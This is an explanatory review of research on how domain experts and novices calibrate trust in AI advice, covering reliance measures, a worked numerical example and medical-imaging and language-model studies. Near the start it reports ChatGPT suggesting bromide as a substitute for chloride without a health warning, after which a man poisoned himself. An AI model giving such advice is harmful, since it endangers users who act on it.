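# Experts and novices using AI: trust calibration, awareness of model limits and checking of outputs

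## Who counts as an expert or a novice, and what trust in AI means

A cardiologist and a patient can ask the same chatbot the same question and get much the same reply. Researchers in human-AI interaction study how well each of them judges the reply, especially whether they accept correct replies and notice wrong ones. The field grew out of older work on autopilots and industrial control, and now covers medicine, programming, data analysis and the supervision of AI agents, which are systems that carry out many-step tasks with little human input.

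Knowledge of a subject can help users notice what an AI's answer leaves out. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After reading on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of table salt for three months. He then came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre; the upper limit of normal is 7.3. When the clinicians asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply again included bromide. They noticed that, although the reply mentioned that context matters, it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

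The comparison is loose. The man's chat log is unavailable, so the exact answer he received is unknown, the models involved are old, and the clinicians asked their question knowing what bromide had done to their patient. The man was also not a complete beginner. He had studied nutrition in college, and that background inspired the experiment. He had a theory about chloride but did not know enough to see the danger of replacing it with bromide. The clinicians reached the diagnosis with help from poison-control colleagues and a medical reference work, so part of their advantage was knowing where to look.

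### Three kinds of expertise

The word "expert" can mean several things, which affect people's use of AI differently. Domain expertise is knowledge and skill in the subject of the task, such as radiology or statistics. Tool experience is how long or how often a person has used a given AI system. AI literacy is general knowledge of how AI systems work and what they can and cannot do. A novice is a person with little domain expertise in the task, though they may well be an expert in something else.

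Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, counts a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust as a beginner at Rust. That engineer may have used coding agents every day for a year and understand language models well, yet still be poorly placed to spot an error in a fluent explanation of Rust's memory rules. The paper's other example is an accountant who has never used Python but states exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and catches the case that the script mishandles at the month's end. The accountant is an expert at that task without being able to write the script. AI literacy can also exist without subject knowledge. A machine-learning researcher reading a chatbot's comments on a blood test knows that chatbots make things up, but may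 have no idea which potassium values are normal.

Awareness of model limits is narrower than AI literacy. It means knowing which kinds of tasks and cases an AI system tends to fail on. A radiologist might learn from long use that a detection tool misses a certain type of fracture, without knowing how the tool works.

Confusing the three leads to wrong conclusions. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that set much of the field's vocabulary, cite a comparison in which pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did. They attribute the difference to the pilots' familiarity with automation, which is tool experience, so the comparison is not evidence that experts rely too much. Greater reliance is also a fault only where the automation is wrong.

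Few studies measure the kinds of expertise separately. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng, 2026) did, sorting 85 people into four groups by self-rated knowledge of home energy use and self-rated AI literacy. It defines AI literacy more broadly, to include skill in communicating with an AI system and using it towards a goal. Each participant worked with GPT-4o to find five changes in behaviour that would cut a household's energy use. Of 20 measures of how people worked, only the rate at which they identified appliances differed significantly between the groups, and AI literacy, not domain knowledge, accounted for that difference. But twenty tests at the usual 5% threshold produce about one such result by chance, and groups of roughly twenty people can hide real differences, so the study does not settle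 which kind of expertise matters more.

### How studies decide who is an expert

Studies of AI in medicine typically separate experts from non-experts by years of experience or level of training, according to *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 studies, 34 of which examined expertise. Both are easy to record, but the dividing line varies between studies, so a qualified specialist may count as an expert beside a trainee and a non-expert beside a subspecialist. Years of experience also measure exposure rather than skill, and *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler) explains that experience builds expertise only where the task is predictable and people get immediate, accurate feedback. A doctor who rarely learns how patients fared after diagnosis can practise for twenty years without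 becoming much more accurate.

Job titles are an even cruder measure of expertise. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave a data-science task to 20 professionals at a large technology company: five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. They classed eight of them as experts based on a survey score rather than job title. Three of the eight were not data scientists, and one product manager outscored four of the five data scientists. But the score averages 28 self-reported items, some of them about how often the person does data science with AI help, so it mixes tool experience into domain expertise. In this sample, people with higher scores also reported more trust in delegating work to AI (a correlation of 0.51), but part of that link may only reflect frequent AI users being comfortable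 with AI.

Other studies rely mainly on a self-rating. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice on used-car listings, measured domain expertise with one question, answered on a five-point scale: "How familiar are you with assessing the prices of used cars?" It measured familiarity with AI separately, using three questions. Any self-rating depends on metacognition, a person's judgement of how much they know and how well they have done, and people who know little about a subject may also be unable to tell how little they know. Peer ratings may not help much. *Expert Status and Performance*, a study of experienced life scientists, reports a correlation of 0.85 between people's ratings of their own expertise and their peers' ratings of them. The scientists largely agreed on who the experts were, but their agreement is not evidence that those experts were accurate.

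A test of skill avoids these problems because it comes closest to measuring superior performance that a person can reproduce, which Larrick and Feiler treat as a mark of real expertise. Researchers can test AI literacy in the same way. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes a test for professionals outside information technology, built around realistic work tasks. But tests cover only part of a job, and many fields have no agreed right answer to score against, as when a magistrate decides a sentence or a teacher grades an essay.

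Anthropic's analysis uses a model to read each transcript and rate the user's apparent expertise. This works at a scale no survey could reach, but the rating depends partly on what users ask the agent to verify. A finding from this data that experts check more would therefore be partly circular.

Many experiments include no experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice in the right cases. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Much of the general evidence on reliance is therefore about novices with little at stake.

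### Trust, reliance and the match with capability

Trust is the belief or feeling that the AI will be right, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether a person follows, changes or rejects the AI's output. Lee and See made this distinction for automation in general. In their account, which borrows a framework from social psychology, trust is an attitude shaped by beliefs about a system. Trust then shapes the intention to rely on the system, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

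People may also rely on AI that they don't trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had little trust in AI systems, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, yet they relied on them heavily. They thought more highly of human experts but avoided asking them for fear of seeming incompetent. Ma and colleagues similarly found that professionals' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the work.

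Trust questionnaires are therefore a poor measure of behaviour. Raees and Papangelis add that people can trust a system highly simply because it agrees with them, right or wrong. Chat logs have a different limitation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they record what users type next but mostly miss private beliefs and later decisions. Studies rarely measure attitudes, actions and performance together. In Jackson and colleagues' review, only five of 45 studies did so for clinicians.

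Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. Lee and See describe the same failures with machinery as misuse and disuse. They cite pilots who did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Lee and See recommended trust that matches what the system can do, which may mean lowering trust as well as raising it. Jackson and colleagues now recommend the same for medical AI.

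Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust or reliance follows the AI's actual reliability, both overall and from case to case. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a user has 80% confidence in every answer, the user's confidence is correct on average but doesn't help them decide which answers to doubt. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce little or no difference in trust. They also describe trust as varying in specificity. A user with high functional specificity might trust a system's translations but doubt its arithmetic, and one with high temporal specificity changes their trust as conditions change. Formulas for calibration differ, and the choice of formula affects who looks well calibrated.

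### Being able to check, and checking

Verification means checking an AI output against evidence other than how plausible it sounds. Examples include running a program on a case with a known result and opening a cited article to see whether it supports the claim. Rereading an answer to see whether it sounds right does not count. Domain expertise should help, because an expert knows which test to run and what the result should look like.

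Vigilance, the readiness to keep checking over time, is separate from the skill to check, which a person can have and not use. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew were professional mariners, but they failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on this kind of lapse. Complacency, or too little monitoring of a machine that usually works, arises when people are doing several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. It appeared in both expert and naive participants, and simple practice did not eliminate it. The review predates chatbots, and watching a control panel differs from reading a written answer. Still, the review attributes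 complacency to divided attention rather than ignorance, so there is little reason to expect professional knowledge alone to remove it.

Parasuraman and Manzey also discuss automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion instead of searching for evidence themselves. It produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. People can also over-rely on a machine because they lack knowledge, as when someone checks an answer carefully but fails to find the mistake. More training in the subject might help that person, but it would do much less for someone who never checked.

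Jung and colleagues found little support for the natural expectation that experts are better calibrated than novices and check more. Experts can often work out their own answer to compare with the AI's, and they are more likely to notice odd details. Jung and colleagues therefore predicted that people with little domain knowledge would rely on the model and keep their exchanges brief, while knowledgeable people would continue longer to validate its suggestions. They also predicted that high AI literacy could make up for a lack of domain knowledge. Their results were nearly uniform and gave neither prediction much support, but the study was too small to rule them out.

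The medical evidence is mixed, and it shows that the expectation combines more than one claim. In Jackson and colleagues' review, four of five studies that compared attitudes found that experts trusted AI less than non-experts did or thought it less helpful. But lower trust is not necessarily better calibrated, because a specialist who doubts every suggestion will reject the AI's good advice along with its mistakes.

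## How to measure whether trust tracks reliability

Researchers need to know what a person would have answered without the AI to tell whether that person doubts its advice mainly when it is wrong or doubts all of it. Suppose a radiologist opens a mammogram with the AI's marks already on it and reaches the same conclusion as the AI. The radiologist might have reached that conclusion without the marks, or a different one. Most experiments on reliance therefore ask for an answer to each case before the AI's advice and another after it.

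### The two-stage experiment

The design comes from psychological research on advice, in which a "judge" gives an answer, hears from an "advisor" and then answers again. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) adapted it to AI and proposed measures for it. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use these measures.

Their 199 online participants tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each practised on two reviews with feedback and then judged 16 more without it. For each review, participants marked it genuine or fake and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's verdict, and half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced it. Finally, they kept or changed their answer and rated their confidence again. Each correct decision earned a small bonus.

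The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. In four of them the first answer and the advice match. Schemmer and colleagues leave these out, because a person who gives the same answer throughout might be relying on the AI or on themselves. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise infers reliance only from disagreements. An older scoring method, which Raees and Papangelis found in ten experiments, counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person had already made the mistake alone.

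Twenty of the 22 experiments in that review used two or more stages. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, built the design into a live trivia tournament, recording each team's guess before revealing the AI's. But in much everyday use, people don't commit to an answer before they see the AI's. A novice who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often has no answer of their own, and having to give one may change how they treat the reply. The order can matter for professionals too. Jackson and colleagues cite a medical study in which clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment.

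### Measuring what people do with advice

Schemmer and colleagues summarise behaviour with two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance** = wrong first answers that the person changed to match correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** = correct first answers that the person kept against wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers that met wrong advice.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1. A low score on the first means the person often kept a wrong answer when the AI gave the right one. A low score on the second means they often dropped a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Scoring 1 on both would require recognising every error, which Schemmer and colleagues regard as a theoretical goal. Some AI errors follow a pattern that a person can learn, but others are random and give the person nothing to recognise them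 by.

Both rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agree. They therefore don't count the times when an expert checks a shared answer and discovers that it was wrong, even though good verification should catch such errors.

For numerical estimates, researchers often use weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. If someone values a used car at $8,000, sees an AI valuation of $10,000 and settles on $9,500, they have moved $1,500 of the $2,000 between the two, a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it doesn't show whether moving made the estimate more accurate. If the car is worth $8,000, a weight of 0.75 means the person moved from a correct estimate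 to one that is $1,500 too high.

Medical studies seldom measure these errors directly. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 33 measured performance, mostly as the share of correct decisions. Eighteen measured what clinicians did with the advice, and most of those recorded how often clinicians agreed with the AI or switched their answer. Only two measured agreement with wrong advice.

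### A worked example

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 80 right. Working alone, an expert gets 85 right and a novice 60, and each person's errors are independent of the AI's. Multiplying the proportions gives the expected share of cases for each combination of right and wrong answers. For example, the expert is right and the AI wrong in 0.85 × 0.20 of the cases, or 17 out of 100.

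| Before seeing the AI's advice | Expert | Novice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person and AI both right | 68 | 48 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 17 | 12 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 12 | 32 |
| Person and AI both wrong | 3 | 8 |

The expert disagrees with the AI 29 times and is right in 17 of those cases. The novice disagrees 44 times and is right in only 12. If both always deferred to the AI, both would score 80, which is 5 points lower for the expert and 20 points higher for the novice.

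So the rate at which people follow advice does not by itself show under-reliance or over-reliance. If nothing in a case shows whether the AI has erred, the expert should always ignore it and the novice should always follow it. The novice would then replace 12 of their own right answers with wrong ones, but following the AI would still be the better policy. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) allows for this by distinguishing reliance judged by its outcome from reliance judged by the strategy behind it.

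Now suppose the cases do contain some clues. The expert adopts 9 of the AI's 12 valid corrections (a relative AI reliance of 75%) and keeps 13 of the 17 correct answers that the AI disputes (a relative self-reliance of 76%). Adding the 68 cases that both had right gives a final score of 90. The novice adopts 28 of 32 valid corrections (88%) but keeps only 3 of 12 disputed correct answers (25%), and ends at 79.

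The novice made better use of the AI if judged by improvement, gaining 19 points to the expert's 5, but finished one point below what the AI would have scored alone. The expert beat both the AI's score and their own unaided score. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only when the final score exceeds both, so only the expert meets this standard.

Final accuracy alone also hides which mistakes people made. The expert could have reached 90 by accepting all 12 corrections but giving up 7 of the 17 correct answers. That is over-reliance, and the expert would need help spotting the AI's errors. Keeping all 17 correct answers but rejecting 7 of the 12 corrections would also have produced 90. An expert who under-relied on the AI in this way would need help spotting their own errors.

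Agreement rates mislead in a different way. The expert and the AI independently reach the same answer in 71 cases, so a high final agreement rate would not be evidence of influence. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, found a similar problem in four medical studies covering 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied widely between the studies.

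Restricting accuracy to the disagreements helps only a little. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives a formula for this measure. The expert scores 22 out of 29 (76%) on it and the novice 31 out of 44 (70%). These scores look similar, although the novice would have scored 32 by following the AI every time.

### The level of trust and its discrimination

The expert and the novice in the example differ in two ways. One is their overall level of reliance on the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The expert chooses the AI's answer in 13 of 29 disagreements (45%) and the novice in 37 of 44 (84%).

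The other difference is discrimination, or how much more readily each follows good advice than bad. The expert follows 75% of the correct advice that contradicts them and 24% of the wrong advice. The novice follows 88% and 75%, respectively. The novice overrides the AI seven times and is right only three times, so they score one point lower than if they had always deferred.

The novice's results conflict on whether the novice trusts the AI too much or too little. Nine of the novice's errors come from accepting wrong advice and four from rejecting correct advice, which looks like over-reliance. But the novice also scored lower than the AI, which suggests the novice should have deferred more. Guo and colleagues point out the same contradiction in published studies and resolve it by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers.

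How often a novice should follow the AI then depends on how well they can spot its errors from the cases themselves. If the cases contain no clues, a rational novice follows the AI in all 44 disagreements, so 84% is too low. If the clues are perfect, a rational novice follows it only in the 32 disagreements where it is right, so 84% is too high.

The comparison also shows how much of the loss comes from each cause. With perfect clues, the best possible score for the novice is 92. A novice who still followed the AI 37 times, but chose those occasions as well as possible, would score 87. The novice therefore loses 5 points by relying on the AI at the wrong level and another 8, from 87 to 79, through poor discrimination. These losses may need different remedies. Telling people how accurate the AI is could correct the level. Guo and colleagues suggest that better incentives, or a design that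 makes people think before accepting an answer, might help those who know the AI's accuracy but choose badly between its answers and their own.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) separates the same two quantities using signal detection theory, a method for studying how people distinguish signal from noise. Following correct advice counts as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. Discrimination (d′) is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for someone who follows correct and wrong advice equally often. Response bias (c) is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It is negative for someone inclined to accept advice and positive for someone inclined to reject it.

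In the worked example, the expert has a d′ of about 1.4 and almost no bias. The novice has a d′ of about 0.5 and a bias of about −0.9. The novice's main weakness is discrimination, as the low d′ shows. Their bias is in a sensible direction, because accepting more advice generally improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the novice.

Real people tend to change their answers less readily than this invented novice. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting fake videos. When AI advice contradicted people's first answer, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They took too little advice, given that the AI was right in 77% of cases overall, and distinguished only modestly between correct and wrong advice.

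Berger and colleagues tested whether discrimination and bias varied with skill, using the five datasets in which the same people had worked with and without AI. They split the participants in each dataset into thirds by their accuracy without AI and found no systematic differences between high and low performers on either measure. Because this compares stronger dermatologists with weaker ones, and stronger lay people with weaker ones, it does not show how professionals differ from novices.

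Either rate alone can make discrimination seem better than it is. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw no highlighting kept 72% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, and Schemmer and colleagues took this as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched from a correct answer to wrong advice 28% of the time, and from a wrong answer to correct advice only 30% of the time. Someone who switched at random in three out of ten disagreements would have produced nearly the same figures. With highlighting, participants followed correct advice 39% of the time and wrong advice 31% of the time, a small sign of discrimination.

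Many changes to how an AI presents its advice affect how much people rely on it without helping them tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the written specifications. Showing the two assessments separately made people follow the advice more when the assessments agreed. But the researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust the advice more. A final score can miss such shifts, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that people with domain expertise are also susceptible to them.

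Experts and novices are also hard to compare because each person's mistakes determine which cases count toward their rates. The AI's 12 corrections for the expert come from cases that misled an expert, while the novice's 32 probably include many easy ones. A lower adoption rate among experts could therefore reflect harder cases as well as greater stubbornness. Skilled people also make fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer cases to measure. With only 12 chances to accept a correction, one changed decision moves the expert's relative AI reliance by about 8 percentage points.

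### How a measure can create its own result

The choice of cases can determine what counts as good reliance. The AI in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, because they needed enough errors to study. A participant who always followed the AI would have scored 50%, less than the 55.5% that participants without highlighting scored unaided. The researchers described the low adoption of correct advice as severe under-reliance, but rejecting most of the advice was a reasonable policy for those 16 reviews.

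The design of a measure can also determine its result before anyone has used the AI. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, September 2026) describes a chatbot testbed that estimates a user's trust and the system's trustworthiness at each step, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The testbed records over-trust if trust exceeds trustworthiness by more than a set threshold, under-trust if it falls short by more than that threshold, and well-calibrated trust otherwise. The thresholds ranged from 0.06 for legal tasks to 0.08 for hiring.

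The trustworthiness score began at 0.925 in every session. Ding and colleagues took it from the underlying model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, which is a weak guide to how well the model handles a particular legal or financial task. The users' starting scores came from a questionnaire and ranged from 0.540 to 0.746. Even the most trusting participant therefore began about 0.18 below the system, far outside the threshold, so all 15 sessions were classed as under-trust before the first exchange. Yet the same people had reported a fairly strong intention to trust the chatbot, averaging 5.0 on a seven-point scale.

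The testbed could also record over-trust where there was none. An observer secretly introduced flaws into some responses and lowered the trustworthiness score before the participant saw the flawed response. The participant's own score could change only at the next step, so someone who spotted the flaw immediately could still appear in the log as over-trusting.

With those caveats, the 144 recorded steps divide as follows:

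| Participants and task | Under-trust | Well calibrated | Over-trust | All steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts, legal | 11 | 16 | 5 | 32 |
| Experts, financial | 4 | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Experts, hiring | 8 | 11 | 15 | 34 |
| Non-experts, legal | 12 | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| Non-experts, financial | 7 | 0 | 20 | 27 |
| Non-experts, hiring | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 |

In total, experts were well calibrated in 35 of 84 steps (42%) and non-experts in 6 of 60 (10%). These totals are weak evidence that domain expertise improves calibration fourfold, because they come from only eight experts and seven non-experts, and repeated steps by one person are not independent observations. Three non-experts in the financial scenario accounted for 20 of their group's 29 over-trust steps. In the hiring scenario, experts over-trusted the AI in a larger share of steps than non-experts did.

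A more basic problem is that the trustworthiness score reflected an observer's judgement of each flaw or correction, and the study did not measure whether the chatbot's answers were right. A participant could assess the chatbot accurately and still be "miscalibrated" because the observer had scored it differently. Ding and colleagues therefore treat the results as a description of their testbed and draw no conclusions about users. For the next version, they propose starting from evidence about the task at hand, or leaving the calibration state undefined until there is enough evidence. They also suggest tasks in which participants choose between options whose quality is independently known, so that researchers can attribute a poor choice to the participant.

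## When the AI is wrong: whether experience protects

Experience protects experts from an AI's wrong advice only if that advice lowers their accuracy less than it lowers novices' accuracy. Experts may do better on the cases the AI gets wrong because they do better on all cases, so researchers need to know how each group does on the same cases without the advice. Most tests of whether experience protects come from medicine, especially from doctors reading scans, and the best-known one lacks this comparison.

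### The mammography experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They gave each one a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each mammogram was a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

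| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers got more than twice as many mammograms right as the inexperienced readers, but still got more than half wrong. The very experienced readers had over 15 years of experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. In it, Thomas Dratsch says he had expected wrong suggestions to sway the less experienced readers but was surprised by the effect on the most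 experienced.

Less experienced readers also moved further towards suggestions that were too high. On the researchers' measure of bias, inexperienced readers averaged 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2.

The AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would accept, and it is unclear how this affected the result. Frequent errors give readers more chances to become suspicious, while Parasuraman and Manzey's review of other kinds of automation suggests that readers may relax when errors are rare.

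A bigger problem is that nobody read these mammograms without suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues compared 12 mammograms that had wrong suggestions with different ones that had correct suggestions. If the 12 were harder to read, some of the drop had nothing to do with the AI. The 26-point gap between the most and least experienced readers on those 12 might also reflect ordinary differences in reading skill. The near-equal scores on the other mammograms don't rule this out, because correct suggestions may have raised the weaker readers' scores to the level of the stronger readers'.

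### Comparisons with unaided reading

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones judged whether X-rays of the arm and hand showed an abnormality. Each person received three examinations, chosen at random from 21. They recorded an answer unaided, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and then its verdict with a percentage confidence. The AI had done well on laboratory test images but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. It gave one of its wrong verdicts with 99.3% confidence.

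When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the radiographers' by 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%. When it was right, the two groups gained about the same amount, 13.0 and 14.7 points. This is what we would expect if experience really protects, since the radiographers lost less from bad advice and still benefited from good advice. Students also said more often that the AI's verdict had changed their mind (33% of the time, against 19% for radiographers).

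The evidence is weak, though. The radiographers gave only 39 final answers on examinations the AI got wrong, so one or two different answers could account for their whole decline. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. Over 40% of participants viewed the X-rays on a phone, and even the radiographers were right only 57% of the time before seeing the AI's output.

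The same data show why it matters to record participants' unaided answers. Both groups did better unaided on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right. If Rainey and colleagues had compared only final answers, as Dratsch and colleagues did, wrong advice would have seemed to do the radiographers almost no harm, because they were 65.2% correct with right advice and 64.3% correct with wrong advice.

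In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans. The radiologists read every scan with and without a commercial AI product, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the software had wrongly marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

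Without the software, each of the three experience groups rated 60% to 63% of the places where it would raise a false alarm as certainly free of an aneurysm. With the false alarms on screen, that share fell to 23% among the inexperienced readers and 47% among the moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63% among the very experienced. Because the groups gave similar ratings without the software, better unaided judgement of these places cannot explain the difference, though each group had only three readers.

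The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with the software. But they followed it whether it was right or wrong, and recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for the false alarms, compared with nine when they read the same places unaided. This may be a good trade, because a missed aneurysm can be fatal and a false alarm usually leads to another scan.

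### Tests with language models

These experiments used or imitated image-reading software. Language models raise a different problem because they can give a number or a diagnosis with a fluent interpretation. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, used ChatGPT-4 Turbo to write 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, each with an estimated risk of cancer. Two breast radiologists checked the reports, agreed on the right answers and made a second version of each with a misleading estimate. Ten residents in their first three years of training and ten in their fourth or fifth year then chose a BI-RADS category and a course of action for every case.

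Each resident saw either the accurate or the misleading version of a case, and the researchers balanced the versions across residents. The accurate and misleading estimates therefore accompanied the same reports, which removes the main weakness of Dratsch and colleagues' design. The study still had no unaided condition.

With misleading estimates, the early-stage residents chose the right course of action in 45.3% of cases, down from 77.3%. The advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, at 89.3% and 90.7%. When the estimate made a cancer look less risky, early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%.

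The advanced residents were still trainees, yet they lost about one point, while the veteran radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study lost 37. The residents almost certainly didn't know more about breast imaging than radiologists with 15 years in the job, so the task probably explains much of the difference. The reports described the findings in words, so residents didn't have to find anything on an image. The misleading estimates were also far off, typically by about 41 percentage points. A resident who recognizes the description of a suspicious lump can see that a low risk estimate doesn't fit it.

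Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report an even sharper contrast. Their tool uses BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, to mark sentences in a child's records that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, then suggests whether the child has autism. The researchers gave 21 clinicians and medical trainees four real cases each, two with the tool and two without, and asked whether they would refer each child for an autism evaluation.

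| Tool's suggestion | Training not completed | Training completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right | 11 of 16 correct (69%) | 9 of 16 correct (56%) |
| Wrong | 0 of 4 correct (0%) | 4 of 6 correct (67%) |

The interaction between training and the tool's correctness was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Leroy and colleagues suggest that experience reduces automation bias but can make clinicians too attached to their own view. The evidence for this is limited, because only ten decisions involved wrong advice and all of them were about two children.

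One of the two cases was also flawed. The researchers had meant to remove any statement of the diagnosis from the records but left in a sentence saying that the child, whom they called River, had autism. The tool wrongly suggested that River did not. With the tool, two of four trained clinicians and neither of two trainees judged the case correctly. Without it, neither of two trained clinicians but three of four trainees did. That the trained clinicians did worse than the trainees without the tool shows how much results can vary in such small groups.

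### Average benefit is a different question

A much larger experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 conditions, with and without an AI's predictions. Yu and colleagues measured the error of each estimate on a scale from 0 to 100 and defined the benefit of AI as the reduction in that error.

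The effect ranged from a 1.4-point improvement for one radiologist to a 1.3-point worsening for another. Yu and colleagues tried to predict who would gain, using years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. The first two are rough measures of domain expertise and the third measures tool experience. None reliably predicted the benefit, alone or together. When the researchers used all three to divide the radiologists into those likely to gain more and those likely to gain less, the two groups gained almost exactly the same amount.

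Unaided skill didn't reliably predict the benefit either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to gain significantly more, but the effect disappeared when they used separate cases for each. Using the same cases allows regression to the mean to distort the result. A radiologist who has bad luck on the unaided cases will appear both unskilled and greatly helped by AI, because the next set of scores will probably be closer to normal. Any study that reports larger gains for low performers needs to measure skill and benefit on separate cases too.

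These findings concern average benefit, which combines the help people get from right advice with the harm they suffer from wrong advice:

Average benefit = (share of cases where the AI is right × gain in those cases) − (share where it is wrong × loss in those cases)

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time. A junior doctor gains 10 points of accuracy when it is right and loses 25 when it is wrong, for an average benefit of 8 − 5 = 3 points. A senior doctor gains 5 and loses 5, for an average benefit of 4 − 1, also 3 points, but wrong advice harms the junior doctor five times as much. Yu and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with experience protecting doctors from wrong advice. It is strong evidence against the idea that a hospital could decide who should have AI help by years of service.

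Yu and colleagues found that the further the AI's prediction was from the truth, the less radiologists gained from it, both across all conditions combined and for half of the individual conditions.

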